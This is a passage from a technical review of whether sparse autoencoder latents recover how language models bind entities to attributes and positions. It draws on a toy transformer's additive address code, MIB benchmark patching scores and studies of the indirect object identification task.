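There is also evidence that SAEs favour larger components over equally useful smaller ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". One attention head's query contains both names, and removing either changes the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount. Across a wide range of training settings, SAEs trained on these activations learned latents for many individual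 names in Mary's role but for few in John's. The vectors for Mary's role were slightly longer. When the researchers subtracted growing fractions of those vectors from the activations, SAEs learned steadily more latents for John's role. This is good evidence that the difference in length was responsible, though it comes from a single head and SAEs trained on one task.

Whether an SAE learns a latent depends on how often the latent is active as well as on its size. Leaving the penalty aside, a latent reduces the average error by roughly its squared size times the share of tokens on which it is active. A tag of size 1 that appears at one token in 20 saves 0.05 per token, while a city-name feature of size 10 that appears once in 100,000 tokens saves 0.001. A dictionary with limited room should therefore learn a common tag before a rare city. At a particular token, however, only size matters,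 so an SAE could contain a good binding latent that is inactive at the tokens where the model needs it.

### Factored, conjunctive and graded codes

Suppose a model binds each attribute to one of n entities and one of m relations, as in Dai and colleagues' grid. A dictionary could represent these bindings in at least three ways.

| Code | Latents needed | Active per token | A combination that training never showed |
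|---|---|---|---|
| Factored: one latent per entity, one per relation | n + m | 2 | Rebuilt from its two parts |
| Conjunctive: one latent per combination | n × m | 1 | Has no latent |
| Graded: activation values give the coordinates | 2 or more | 2 or more | Rebuilt if its coordinates are in the trained range |

With 20 entities and 50 relations, the factored code needs 70 latents and the conjunctive code needs 1,000. Zhang and McCoy regard the number of combinations as a reason to doubt that language models treat each one as a separate unit. The SAE's loss is nevertheless lower when a single latent represents a combination. If the two parts are perpendicular and each has size 1, a factored code has a penalty of about 2λ, while a single latent pointing along their sum has an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Under top-k, using one latent instead of two also leaves room for another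 active latent. The 2024 post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* studies this tendency in a model with two hidden dimensions.

A conjunctive dictionary preserves the binding only if it covers every combination that occurs. In the worked example, suppose the dictionary has a latent for "Lima, first person" but none for "Lima, third person". If the encoder uses the first-person latent for a third-person Lima, the reconstruction is about 9.9 units of Lima plus 0.99 units of the wrong tag. The squared error is only about 2% of the activation's squared norm, but this can be worse than losing the tag entirely, because the model is pointed to the wrong person instead of being left with a tie.

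SAEs can also split a single variable. In the experiments with Mary and John, the head's query records which of the two names came first, a binary variable. The SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations* consistently divided it among ten or more latents, each active on a small, mostly separate group of examples with no clear meaning. Different training runs produced similar latents more often than chance would predict, so training noise does not fully explain the split. The latents together would still record the order.

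Whether a graded code survives depends more on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each encoder builds in an assumption about how concepts lie in space. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. Top-k latents compete, which suits concepts that differ in angle and take up about the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that broke their assumptions.

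Hindupur and colleagues did not test binding, but their argument applies to an ordering index. If the index runs along a straight line, no ReLU latent can be active for the third item alone, because a latent that is active for the third item is also active for every item on one side of it. Either later items would turn on more latents, or a single latent would grow with the index. If the index runs along a curve, each item could have its own latent. Angle also separates the items poorly. If the content has size 10 and the index adds 1 or 2 units in another direction, the two activations are less than 6 degrees apart, whereas the activations for two unrelated cities might be almost perpendicular.

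*Order by Scale* (2025) showed that a small attention-only transformer, trained under controlled conditions, could store an ordered pair as a weighted sum, with the order recorded only in the relative weights. For example, 3x + 2y might mean "x, then y" and 2x + 3y the reverse. Both sums have the same two latents active, so an analysis that only records which latents are active cannot tell them apart. The reconstruction still preserves the order, since with λ = 1 shrinkage would turn 3 and 2 into 2.5 and 1.5.

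The follow-up paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this toy model. In one SAE, a single latent's activation had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of latents, the correlation was below 0.004. Rescaling that one latent swapped 49.8% of all the model's outputs, and 77.8% of the outputs where the latent was active. A standard SAE can therefore learn a magnitude code, at least in a tiny model. *Order by Scale* leaves to future work whether large language models use such a code.

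### Can a good dictionary learn the binding vector?

An SAE could still learn an additive tag despite these problems. If b(k) points the same way in every text, it is a linear feature, which is what an SAE is designed to find. The frequency calculation above suggests that the tag would be worth including in the dictionary. Evidence that binding vectors transfer between tasks supports this argument, and a tag that takes up only a few dimensions also avoids the worst of the spreading effect. How far the argument holds depends on how an SAE handles features that always occur with others.

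Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a closed-form optimal SAE for activations that contain more features than dimensions. They prove that it recovers the original features when these are extremely sparse, meaning that two are almost never active at once. A binding tag cannot meet that condition, because it always accompanies the content it tags. When features are less sparse, the recovered features can shrink or vanish.

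One of their examples shows that a feature can vanish without making the reconstruction worse. Two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along the same axis, so the activation contains only their difference, 0.2. The SAE recovers 0.2 for one feature and 0 for the other, and the reconstruction is exact. The language model has no access to the two original values either. In another example, three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees. The SAE keeps one latent, and the reconstruction loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. Only the second example involves a loss that matters for splicing.

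Another problem arises when two features tend to occur together. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows that the latent for one feature can then fail to activate, or activate only weakly, on tokens where the other is present. The effect depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty and does not require the features to always occur together. A latent for "belongs to the first person" might therefore activate on most cities but not on "Paris", if Paris is common enough for one latent to represent both the city and the tag.

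An SAE's encoder may fail to use the right dictionary vectors even when the dictionary contains them. Classical sparse coding finds the best few vectors by solving a new optimisation problem for each activation, whereas an SAE uses one matrix multiplication and a threshold. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a 2026 paper on generalising to new combinations of concepts, the search can recover the underlying factors under suitable conditions, but the SAE's encoder systematically falls short. A missing binding latent might therefore reflect a weak encoder rather than an unsuitable dictionary. Running the slower search with the same dictionary would distinguish these explanations.

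The reply is easiest to test where the binding vector is known to be additive. *Investigating Relational Composition* reports experiments on a small transformer in which the vector linking an entity and relation to their value is almost exactly the sum of an entity part and a relation part. The SAEs still recovered it only partially.

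## A toy transformer whose binding mechanism is known

When an SAE trained on a large language model has no latent for a binding, the SAE may have missed it, or the model may never have used a variable for that binding. The 2026 paper *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* avoids this ambiguity by studying a transformer small enough to explain completely. The researchers trained it on a single binding task, worked out how it solves the task, and trained SAEs on the activations that hold the bindings. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the co-authors, contains most of the measurements.

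### The task

Each prompt lists five to eight facts and ends with a question. A fact consists of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. With words in place of the synthetic tokens, a fact might be "Alice lives-in Paris," and the question "lives-in Alice ?", whose answer is "Paris". There are 100 possible answers and 1,000 combinations of first entity and relation, which is consistent with a vocabulary of 100 entities and 10 relations.

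The question deliberately reverses the order of entity and relation. If it repeated "Alice lives-in", the model could find the earlier occurrence of those tokens and copy whatever came next. Transformers readily learn to do this with attention heads called induction heads. With the order reversed, the model has to match the entity and the relation to the right fact.

The transformer has two layers, each with two attention heads, and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It is attention-only, without the feed-forward blocks that ordinary transformers have after each attention step. After training on 16 million samples, it answered every validation and test question correctly. The researchers made their measurements on 8,000 held-out prompts.

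### How the circuit works

The comma at the end of each fact is where the model gathers the fact together. Before layer 0, the vector at a comma contains nothing about the fact, and a linear probe for the answer scores 1.13%, about what guessing among 100 answers would give. The two heads of layer 0 then do different jobs:

1. Head 0 writes the address, which identifies the fact's first entity and its relation. A probe reads the combination from this head's output with 100% accuracy.
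2. Head 1 writes the answer. A probe reads the answer with 100% accuracy from head 1's output and 0% from head 0's.

Head 0 does the same at the question mark, where it records the entity and relation that the question asks about.

A head could in principle write an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 combinations. To test this, the researchers averaged head 0's output over all the commas that shared a combination, and compared the averages with a sum:

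address(E, R) ≈ μ + u_E + v_R.

Here μ is a vector common to all addresses, u_E depends only on the entity, and v_R depends only on the relation. The sum explains 99.8% of the variance among the 1,000 averages. If the averages were unrelated, the same formula would explain only about 11%, because it has so few vectors to adjust. The cosine similarity between actual and predicted addresses averages 0.9996 and never falls below 0.9921, but this is less informative because the shared μ already makes all the vectors similar.

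The architecture makes an additive address likely. A head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, and in the first layer each value vector depends on only one token. If head 0 attends to the entity token and the relation token, its output is therefore an entity part plus a relation part, unless its attention weights vary with the particular entity or relation. A full-sized transformer with feed-forward blocks could compute a separate vector for each combination of entity and relation, so the toy result is weak evidence about which form the address would take there.

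Layer 1 does the lookup. Its heads compute a query at the question mark and compare it with a key at every comma. Because the address is a sum, the score is roughly a sum too, with one contribution from a matching entity and another from a matching relation. Suppose each match adds 100 points. On the question about where Alice lives, the comma for "Alice lives-in Paris" scores highest, at 200, because it matches both the entity and the relation. The commas for "Alice works-in Rome" and "Bob lives-in London" each match only one and score 100.

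In the trained model, both heads of layer 1 gave the right comma the highest score in every test prompt. The average lead over the highest-scoring wrong comma was 103.2 for one head and 102.5 for the other. When the researchers paired one head's queries with the other head's keys, the right comma scored highest about as often as expected by chance, so each head does its own matching. The heads then pass on the answer stored at the chosen comma.

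To test whether the model uses the address, the researchers overwrote the address at a wrong comma with one that matched the question, leaving the answer stored there unchanged. They measured the effect as the logit of the wrong comma's answer minus the logit of the right answer, where logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the intact model this difference averaged −24.46, which means odds of tens of billions to one in favour of the right answer over the wrong one.

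With two matching addresses in the list, the model became uncertain between the two answers, as expected if two commas tie in the lookup. Also corrupting the address at the right comma moved the difference to +24.49, so the model preferred the wrong comma's answer as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The patch cannot have worked by inserting an answer, because head 0's output contains no readable answer.

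### What the SAEs recovered

The researchers trained separate SAEs on comma activations from the output of head 0, which contains only the address, and from the residual stream after layer 0, where address and answer are added together. Each SAE had 1,024 latents and used BatchTopK. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this as a variant of the top-k rule that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs. The number of active latents can therefore vary between tokens, and here it averaged k = 8.

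Both reconstructions scored very well on the usual measure, FVE, at about 0.999 for head 0 and 0.997 for the residual stream. The transformer also kept its full task accuracy when it ran on the reconstructions, so its binding behaviour survived.

To find out whether individual latents represented the variables, the researchers computed a score called best-F1. It treats a latent as a detector for a class, such as "the first entity is Alice". Precision is the share of the latent's activations that fall on commas of that class, and recall is the share of the class's commas on which the latent is active. F1 combines them as

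F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either quantity is. For each class one takes the latent with the highest F1, then averages over the classes. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used essentially this score, under the name coverage, on models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. Their classes were facts about the board, such as a knight on f3.

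| Where | Variable | Best-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of head 0 | Entity | 0.585 |
| Output of head 0 | Relation | 0.778 |
| Residual stream after layer 0 | Answer | 0.958 |
| Residual stream after layer 0 | Entity and relation jointly | 0.195 |

The SAE has nearly perfect latents for the answer but no comparable latents for the joint address, although a linear probe on the same residual stream reads the address with 100% accuracy. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents the joint address as a representation that the model uses and a probe can read, but that an SAE does not expose cleanly. The write-up more cautiously calls this a small example of the dark-matter concern that Wattenberg and Viégas raised, not a full demonstration of it.

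### Whether the missing joint latents are a failure

Because each address is the sum of an entity part and a relation part, a dictionary should learn the parts separately, as Wattenberg and Viégas would predict. It would need 100 entity latents and 10 relation latents, with one of each active at every comma. A dictionary with a latent for each combination would need 1,000.

The two dictionaries would get very different scores even if each were perfect. A latent that is active whenever the first entity is Alice has a recall of 1 as a detector for "Alice lives-in", but a precision of only 0.1, because Alice occurs with ten relations. Its F1 is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The table assumes that all 1,000 combinations are equally common.

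| Perfect dictionary for the address | Latents | Active per comma | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per entity and one per relation | 110 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| One per combination | 1,000 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The measured joint score of 0.195 is almost exactly what a dictionary would get if it split the address perfectly into its two parts, so a low joint score is not evidence of failure. The probe's success also does not imply that the model has a separate direction for each combination. A probe can add its evidence for "Alice" to its evidence for "lives-in" and choose the combination with the highest total, which is correct whenever both parts are readable.

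The scores at head 0 are better evidence that something went wrong. A dictionary that had found the two parts would score 1 on both, but the SAE scored 0.585 and 0.778. A latent that never fires on the wrong entity would score 0.585 if it failed to fire on about 59% of the right entity's commas. Someone reading the active latents at a comma often could not tell which entity the fact was about. The SAE still did far better on both variables than a dictionary of pure combinations would, so it had apparently learned some mixture of parts and combinations.

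The training objective may explain the mixture. At head 0, 1,024 latents are enough for either dictionary in the table, and both need fewer than the average of eight active latents allowed. Either could reconstruct the address almost perfectly, as could many hybrids, such as a dictionary with a general latent for Alice and special ones for her most common relations. Using two latents when eight are available does not lower the BatchTopK loss, so training does little to favour the dictionary that people would find easiest to read.

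Simulations by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support this explanation. They built activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with different numbers of active latents. The SAE with an average of 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. The SAEs with 5 or 18 active latents blended several features into single latents, although many latents in the SAE with 18 were still correct. In the toy transformer, the address needs two active latents at head 0, and the address and answer together need three in the residual stream, so k = 8 is well above the number needed in both places. Retraining with k = 2 at head 0 and k = 3 in the residual stream would show how much of the shortfall comes from the choice of k. If entity latents were still poor at those values, the case that SAEs have trouble with relational structure in particular would be much stronger.

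The answer may have come out so much better than the address because its part of the residual stream is longer. Too large a k does not by itself explain the gap, and neither does the number of classes, since entities and answers both have 100. A head's attention weights sum to one, and head 0 has to divide them between the entity and relation tokens, while head 1 can put nearly all of its weight on the answer. If the value vectors were equally long, an even split would leave the entity part half as long as the answer part, with a quarter of its squared length. A good answer latent would then reduce the loss about four times as much as a good entity latent. This is a conjecture, since training could have compensated by making some value vectors longer, but measuring the parts in the model would test it.

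Some of the gap may also come from the scoring method. Best-F1 gives no credit when several latents split a class, for instance if one latent covers half of Alice's commas and another covers the rest. Karvonen and colleagues address this with a second measure, board reconstruction. It collects every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some fact about the board, then counts the fact as present when any of those latents is active. Applied to the toy transformer, a similar rule would distinguish an SAE that split "Alice" into several reliable latents from one that mixed her with other entities.

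F1 also reduces each latent to on or off, so it would miss graded latents like the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*. The values of eight active latents could together identify an entity perfectly even though none of them is a clean detector.

### What carries over to language models

The three claims do not all hold or all fail for this transformer. The model still binds correctly on reconstructions, but no clean latent exposes the joint address, and the address is not concentrated in the error. At head 0, the address accounts for almost all the variation between commas, so an FVE of 0.999 means that the SAE reconstructed nearly all of the address. The hypothetical SAE that erases binding while keeping an FVE of 0.995 could not exist at a site like this one. A probe might still detect a faint trace of the address in the error, but the model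 does not need that trace to answer correctly.

However, accuracy can stay at 100% even when an SAE damages the address. Transformers normally divide query-key scores by the square root of the head's dimension before applying the softmax. If each head here has 128 dimensions, half of the 256, a lead of 103 becomes about 9.1. If the damage halved that lead, the right comma would still get 93% of the attention against seven other positions tied for second place. Measuring the lead itself on reconstructions would reveal the damage.

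The toy SAEs also had an unusually easy task. An ideal dictionary for the residual stream would need only 210 latents: 100 for entities, 10 for relations and 100 for answers. Assuming an even spread, each combination of entity and relation appeared about 100,000 times in the model's training data, so none was rare. SAEs for large language models, by contrast, have far more features to represent than latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents, whereas the toy SAEs probably had too many. Poor latents may therefore have different causes in the toy model and in large models.

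The address consists of the entity's identity and the relation's identity, unlike much of what researchers have found in pretrained models. It is closest to the lexical signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in long lists. The grid that Dai and colleagues describe instead records where the entity and the relation come in the order, whatever their names. An SAE could preserve one kind of address well and the other badly.

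Entities and relations in the toy task also appear to come from separate vocabularies, so a plain sum is enough, without the unequal weights in *Order by Scale*. A transformer's solution therefore depends on the task, even with an architecture this simple.

Most importantly, the SAEs were trained only on commas from the task, where the address competed only with the answer for active latents. In ordinary text, it would compete with much more information.

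## Do SAE latents carry binding variables in pretrained models?

Researchers could work out the toy transformer's whole mechanism, but they cannot yet do this for a large pretrained model. They can still propose a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list, and test whether changing part of an activation affects the model's behaviour as changing that variable would. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of test on SAE latents, on the raw entries of activation vectors, and on directions learned for the purpose. The benchmark is relevant to binding because one of its variables is an ordering index.

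### The multiple-choice causal model

Two of the benchmark's tasks, MCQA and ARC Easy, are multiple choice, and the model has to reply with a letter. MCQA questions are synthetic and contain their own answers. For example, one prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks what colour salmon meat is, and lists the options A gray, B black, C white and D pink. ARC Easy has the same format but uses real grade-school science questions.

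Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the model does this in two steps. It first finds the right option's position in the list, an ordering index from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that position, which is called dereferencing. They write the hypothesis as a causal model, a small program whose variables an experimenter can set by hand. The variables are the prompt, the ordering index and the answer token. In the salmon example, the index is 4 and the answer token is D. The program does not describe how the model arrives at the index. Binding matters in the lookup, when the model has already identified pink as the right answer and has to retrieve its letter.

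The index and the answer token normally change together, so the researchers pair each base prompt with counterfactual prompts that pull them apart. One counterfactual for the salmon question lists E gray, Z black, F pink and L white. Its index is 3 and its answer token is F. Moving one variable at a time from this prompt into the base run gives different predictions:

| What moves into the base run | Predicted answer |
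|---|---|
| Nothing | D |
| The ordering index, 3 | C, the third letter in the base list |
| The answer token | F |

The experimenters then do the same to the language model by activation patching, with the counterfactual prompt as the source and the base prompt as the destination. Mueller and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the patched language model gives the answer the causal model predicts, excluding pairs the unpatched language model gets wrong. They patch the residual stream at either the last token of the prompt or the letter of the correct option. For each layer they keep the better of the two scores, and they report both the mean over layers and the best layer.

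### Choosing what to swap

The crudest patch overwrites the whole vector. Where the vector holds both the index and the answer token, this patch moves both, so moving the index alone requires patching only part of the vector.

One way is to learn a mask over a fixed set of features. If f(b) and f(c) are the feature values on the base and the counterfactual prompt, the patch sets them to

f = (1 − m) ⊙ f(b) + m ⊙ f(c),

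where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and m has one value between 0 and 1 for each feature. Training adjusts m until the patched model gives the predicted answers as often as possible, while a falling temperature pushes every entry of m towards 0 or 1. The features can be the raw entries of the activation vector, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, or principal components, or SAE latents. For the latents they used public SAEs: Gemma Scope for Gemma-2 2B and a similar collection, Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B.

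Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions instead of choosing among existing ones. It looks for k perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U, and patches

h_new = h(b) + UUᵀ(h(c) − h(b)),

which copies over only the component inside the subspace that U spans. Mueller and colleagues set k to 16 for the ordering index. For the answer token they used half the width of the residual stream, because token identities take up many more dimensions. DAS builds its directions for the very variable under test, so they treat it as a skyline, a mark of what a good linear method can reach.

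A mask over SAE latents is also trained with supervision, but only to choose among the SAE's existing latents. Training included no penalty on the number of latents a mask selects, so a mask could swap thousands of them. A high score would therefore show that the dictionary separates the index from everything else, but not that it has a single latent for "third option".

### The scores

The table gives the mean over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last column gives the penalty, calculated from the published scores as the neurons' score minus the latents' score.

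| Task, model | Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector | SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, Gemma | Ordering index | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) | 9 (10) |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | Answer token | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) | 12 (10) |
| ARC Easy, Llama | Ordering index | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) | 14 (15) |
| ARC Easy, Llama | Answer token | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) | 11 (6) |
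| MCQA, Gemma | Ordering index | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) | 12 (19) |
| MCQA, Gemma | Answer token | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) | 11 (9) |
| MCQA, Llama | Ordering index | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | 8 (8) |
| MCQA, Llama | Answer token | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) | 6 (1) |

Neurons beat SAE latents in every row. This is a poor result for SAEs, since people train them because single neurons are hard to interpret. DAS beats the latents on the index by 17 to 28 points at the best layer, so these models do have a subspace that carries the index cleanly.

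Learning features without supervision does not explain the SAEs' poor results, because principal components are unsupervised too, and on ARC Easy a mask over them matched or slightly beat neurons on the index, with layer means of 64 for Gemma and 72 for Llama. Principal components did much worse on MCQA, where Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 training examples were too few to compute good components.

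Averaged across layers, the penalty is almost the same for the ordering index (8 to 14 points, mean 10.75) and the answer token (6 to 12 points, mean 10). They differ only at the best layer, where the penalty averages 13 points for the index and 6.5 for the answer token. At that layer, the index has the larger penalty in three of the four settings and an equal one in the fourth.

### Whether the index suffers more than other information

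It is easy to read too much into the best-layer difference. At the last layer of the last token, the residual stream holds the model's output, so overwriting the whole vector there is certain to change the answer. This is why the whole-vector column has a best score of 100 for every answer token, and why neurons score 99 or 100. The ordering index has no layer where success is guaranteed in this way. The ceiling of 100 may also hide part of the SAEs' disadvantage on the answer token, because neurons have no room to score higher. Layer means, by contrast, understate all the gaps because they include layers where neither token holds the variable and every method fails.

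Sampling noise is another problem, and the table of scores has no error bars. MCQA has 110 training questions and 50 test questions, so a mask over many thousands of latents was trained on only about 300 prompt pairs. If three pairs per test question gave 150 independent trials, a score of 65 would have a standard error of about 4 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because pairs built on the same question are not independent. ARC Easy has 2,251 training and 1,188 test questions, which lowers the standard error to between 1 and 2 points. The index penalties of 9 and 14 on ARC Easy are much larger than that. They are also about as large as the MCQA penalties, so a shortage of training data cannot be the main cause. The variation between training runs is unknown.

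For comparison, the benchmark includes RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), which covers facts that involve no binding in context: the country, continent and language of cities. The model learned in training that Paris is in France, so the prompt does not have to supply the link. A successful patch of the "country" features from another city changes the answer to a question about the country but not the answer about the continent. Averaged over layers, the SAE penalty on RAVEL is only 1 to 4 points across the three attributes and two models. Results at the best layers are more mixed, from 1 point in the SAEs' favour to 9 points against them.

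These raw scores have different baselines, so the ordering index's seemingly far larger loss can't be compared directly with the loss for stored facts. The multiple-choice scores average over three kinds of counterfactual, which change the position of the right option, the letters, or both. When only the letters change, the index is the same in both prompts and the causal model predicts no change. A patch that does nothing is therefore right on all those pairs and wrong on the rest, so it scores 33 on the index. It scores 0 on the answer token and about 50 on RAVEL, where Mueller and colleagues balanced the prompts so that half of them ask about an attribute that should not change.

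Averaged over layer means, neurons score only 59 on RAVEL, barely above what a useless patch would score, so there was little margin for the SAEs to lose. The next table subtracts the useless patch's score from both methods' scores and gives the share of the neurons' remaining margin that the latents lose, pooled over models and tasks.

| Variable | Score of a patch that does nothing | Margin lost, layer means | Margin lost, best layer |
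|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering index | 33 | 34% | 28% |
| RAVEL attributes | about 50 | 33% | 25% |
| Answer token | 0 | 12% | 7% |

On this measure the ordering index does worse than the identity of the answer token and about the same as a city's country or continent. The calculation is rough, especially for RAVEL, where the margins are small, but it removes most of the apparent contrast between binding and stored knowledge. A more cautious reading of MIB is that SAE latents separate several kinds of abstract variable, including the ordering index, worse than neurons do.

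The size of the penalty probably also depends on which SAEs one tests. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran the country and continent part of RAVEL on 40 cities with four public SAEs. At the two layers they report in detail, neurons scored 71 to 73 and DAS 94 to 96. The best SAE, a top-k model from OpenAI, scored 70 to 73, about the same as the neurons, and the other three scored between 39 and 64. Even the neurons separated the two attributes poorly at the earlier layer, where swapping the "country" neurons changed the country 96% of the time but left the continent unchanged only 46% of the time. MIB used one SAE collection per model, so it is hard to tell whether its results reflect a limit of sparse dictionaries or a weakness of those particular ones.

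### The error stays behind in the swap

The patch on SAE latents has a feature that matters for the whole question of where binding information goes. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues change only the chosen latents' contributions and keep the base prompt's reconstruction error. The patched activation is

h_new = h(b) + D[m ⊙ (z(c) − z(b))],

where z is the SAE's code and D its dictionary. The error e(b) sits inside h(b) and never changes. Whatever the error records about the ordering index keeps its old value, and no choice of mask can move it.

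Suppose the index is a number along one direction, the SAE reconstructs 60% of it, and the model picks the option nearest to that number. The base index is 4. Swapping in every latent from a prompt with index 3 moves the number to 3.4, so the model still picks the third option. Swapping in the latents from a prompt with index 1 moves it only to 2.2, so the model picks the second option instead of the first. If the SAE error held part of the index, swaps would therefore fail mainly when the two indices are far apart, and the model would pick an option between them. Sorting MIB's failures by this distance would be an easy way to look for the pattern.

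The published scores already contain a weaker clue. Turning on every entry of a neuron mask is the same as swapping the whole vector, but turning on every entry of an SAE mask gives the counterfactual's reconstruction plus the base prompt's reconstruction error. If that error were irrelevant to the task, the full SAE mask would work as well as the whole-vector swap, and the best SAE mask could hardly score lower. On the ordering index, the SAE mask's best score is below the whole-vector swap's in all four settings, by 4, 5, 12 and 3 points. Either training failed to find a good mask that was available, or the base prompt's error kept the model giving its original answer.

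Neither explanation is specific to binding. On the answer token, SAE latents fall short of the whole-vector swap by 11, 6, 10 and 1 points, slightly more in total than on the index. The two comparisons may come from different layers, so the totals can't establish which variable the latents capture better, but there is no sign in them that the error holds a larger share of the index than of an ordinary token. The two explanations could be distinguished by letting the mask swap or keep the error as one additional feature. If scores rose to the level of neurons, the missing information was in the error, and if they stayed low, the latents themselves mix the index with other information.

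Keeping the error also limits what MIB can show about behaviour, because the language model never runs on the reconstruction alone in these tests. The SAE scores measure how well latents isolate a variable, and they don't show whether the model would stay accurate with the reconstruction spliced in.

### A higher skyline, and no new SAE scores

In late 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the part on causal variables, with two methods. Both extend DAS by passing features through a nonlinear function during training, and one also adds a small neural network. On MCQA with Llama, the version with the network raised the layer mean for the ordering index from 77 to 81 and the best layer from 91 to 94. Gains on RAVEL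 were larger, at 8 to 12 points in layer means. Nobody submitted an SAE or any entry for ARC, so the competition added no SAE results to those in MIB.

Arad and colleagues warn that the higher scores may be misleading. A flexible enough method can learn to compute the variable itself and so appear to find it in a model that never uses it, a problem probes have long had. The gap between SAE latents and the best supervised method may therefore partly reflect that method's flexibility. The warning does not affect the comparison with neurons, because a mask over neurons has the same kind of supervision as a mask over latents.

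### Earlier work on indirect object identification

The first careful comparisons between SAE latents and supervised features used GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete a sentence about Mary and John at the store with the name that appears only once. To do this, the model has to track which name occurs twice and where it appeared, so the task involves a simple binding of names to positions. MIB includes the task but reports no SAE scores for it.

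*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) started by building a dictionary by hand. Each prompt has three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For every value of an attribute, the researchers averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The reconstruction of an activation is then

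a ≈ ā + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order).

This dictionary represents each activation with only three active vectors, all with known meanings. To change the order attribute, one subtracts the vector for its current value and adds the vector for the other value. In the parts of the model involved in the task, these edits gave the same next word as patching in the real counterfactual activation more than 80% of the time. This shows that a sparse, additive code for name and order was there for an SAE to find in this model.

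The researchers then counted how many SAE latents they had to exchange to get the same effect. They used a greedy search to choose latents separately for each prompt. This is more lenient than MIB's single mask because it doesn't penalize an SAE for splitting a variable into many latents, as the SAEs trained on this task did with the order attribute. Exchanging latents in SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order attribute and, to a small extent, the single name, but it took more latents than with the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more, and these edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. The web-text SAEs did about as well as an SAE trained on the task with its dictionary vectors frozen at their random initial values.

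The researchers had not tuned their SAEs much and say that doing so might improve the results significantly. Their finding about SAEs trained on web text is more relevant to binding, since public SAEs are also trained on general text. But it concerns older SAEs on a very small model.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result on the same task and model in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. Earlier work had found that some heads pass on a "positional signal" about the repeated name, but had not established what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 5 with its SAE latents plus the reconstruction error, then set one latent at a time to zero. Zeroing any one of three latents clearly reduced the model's preference for the right name. All three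 were active on a repeated name that had earlier stood next to "and", either before or after it. This suggested that the signal records which side of "and" the name was on.

They tested the idea without the SAEs by taking the attention outputs from prompts with different names, extra text at the start and more text between the two mentions, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. It kept 43% when the prompts changed only "and" to "alongside". The latents had pointed to a real variable that people had missed, which records a relation between a name and its surroundings.

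SAE latents can therefore carry information of this kind in a form people can read. However, the variable is narrow. It depends on one connecting word, and a latent for "the name after 'and'" would be little use for tracking the seventh of twenty boxes. It also sits in the output of an attention layer, where a handful of heads had just computed it. MIB instead uses the residual stream, which holds all the model's information at that token, and the supervised dictionaries use places including the queries of a later head. The signal's frequency and size may well differ between these places, and so may the SAE's chance of learning it.

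### Latents for two objects and for the relation between them

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) directly compares latents for entities with latents for a relation. Zhou investigated why vision-language models raise false alarms about construction workers near excavators. Zhou edited 355 photographs to make pairs of images that are identical except that the same cut-out worker stands close to the excavator in one and far from it in the other. Detecting a worker and an excavator is not enough to tell the two images apart, just as knowing the set {Alice, Bob, Paris, London} is not enough to tell where Bob lives.

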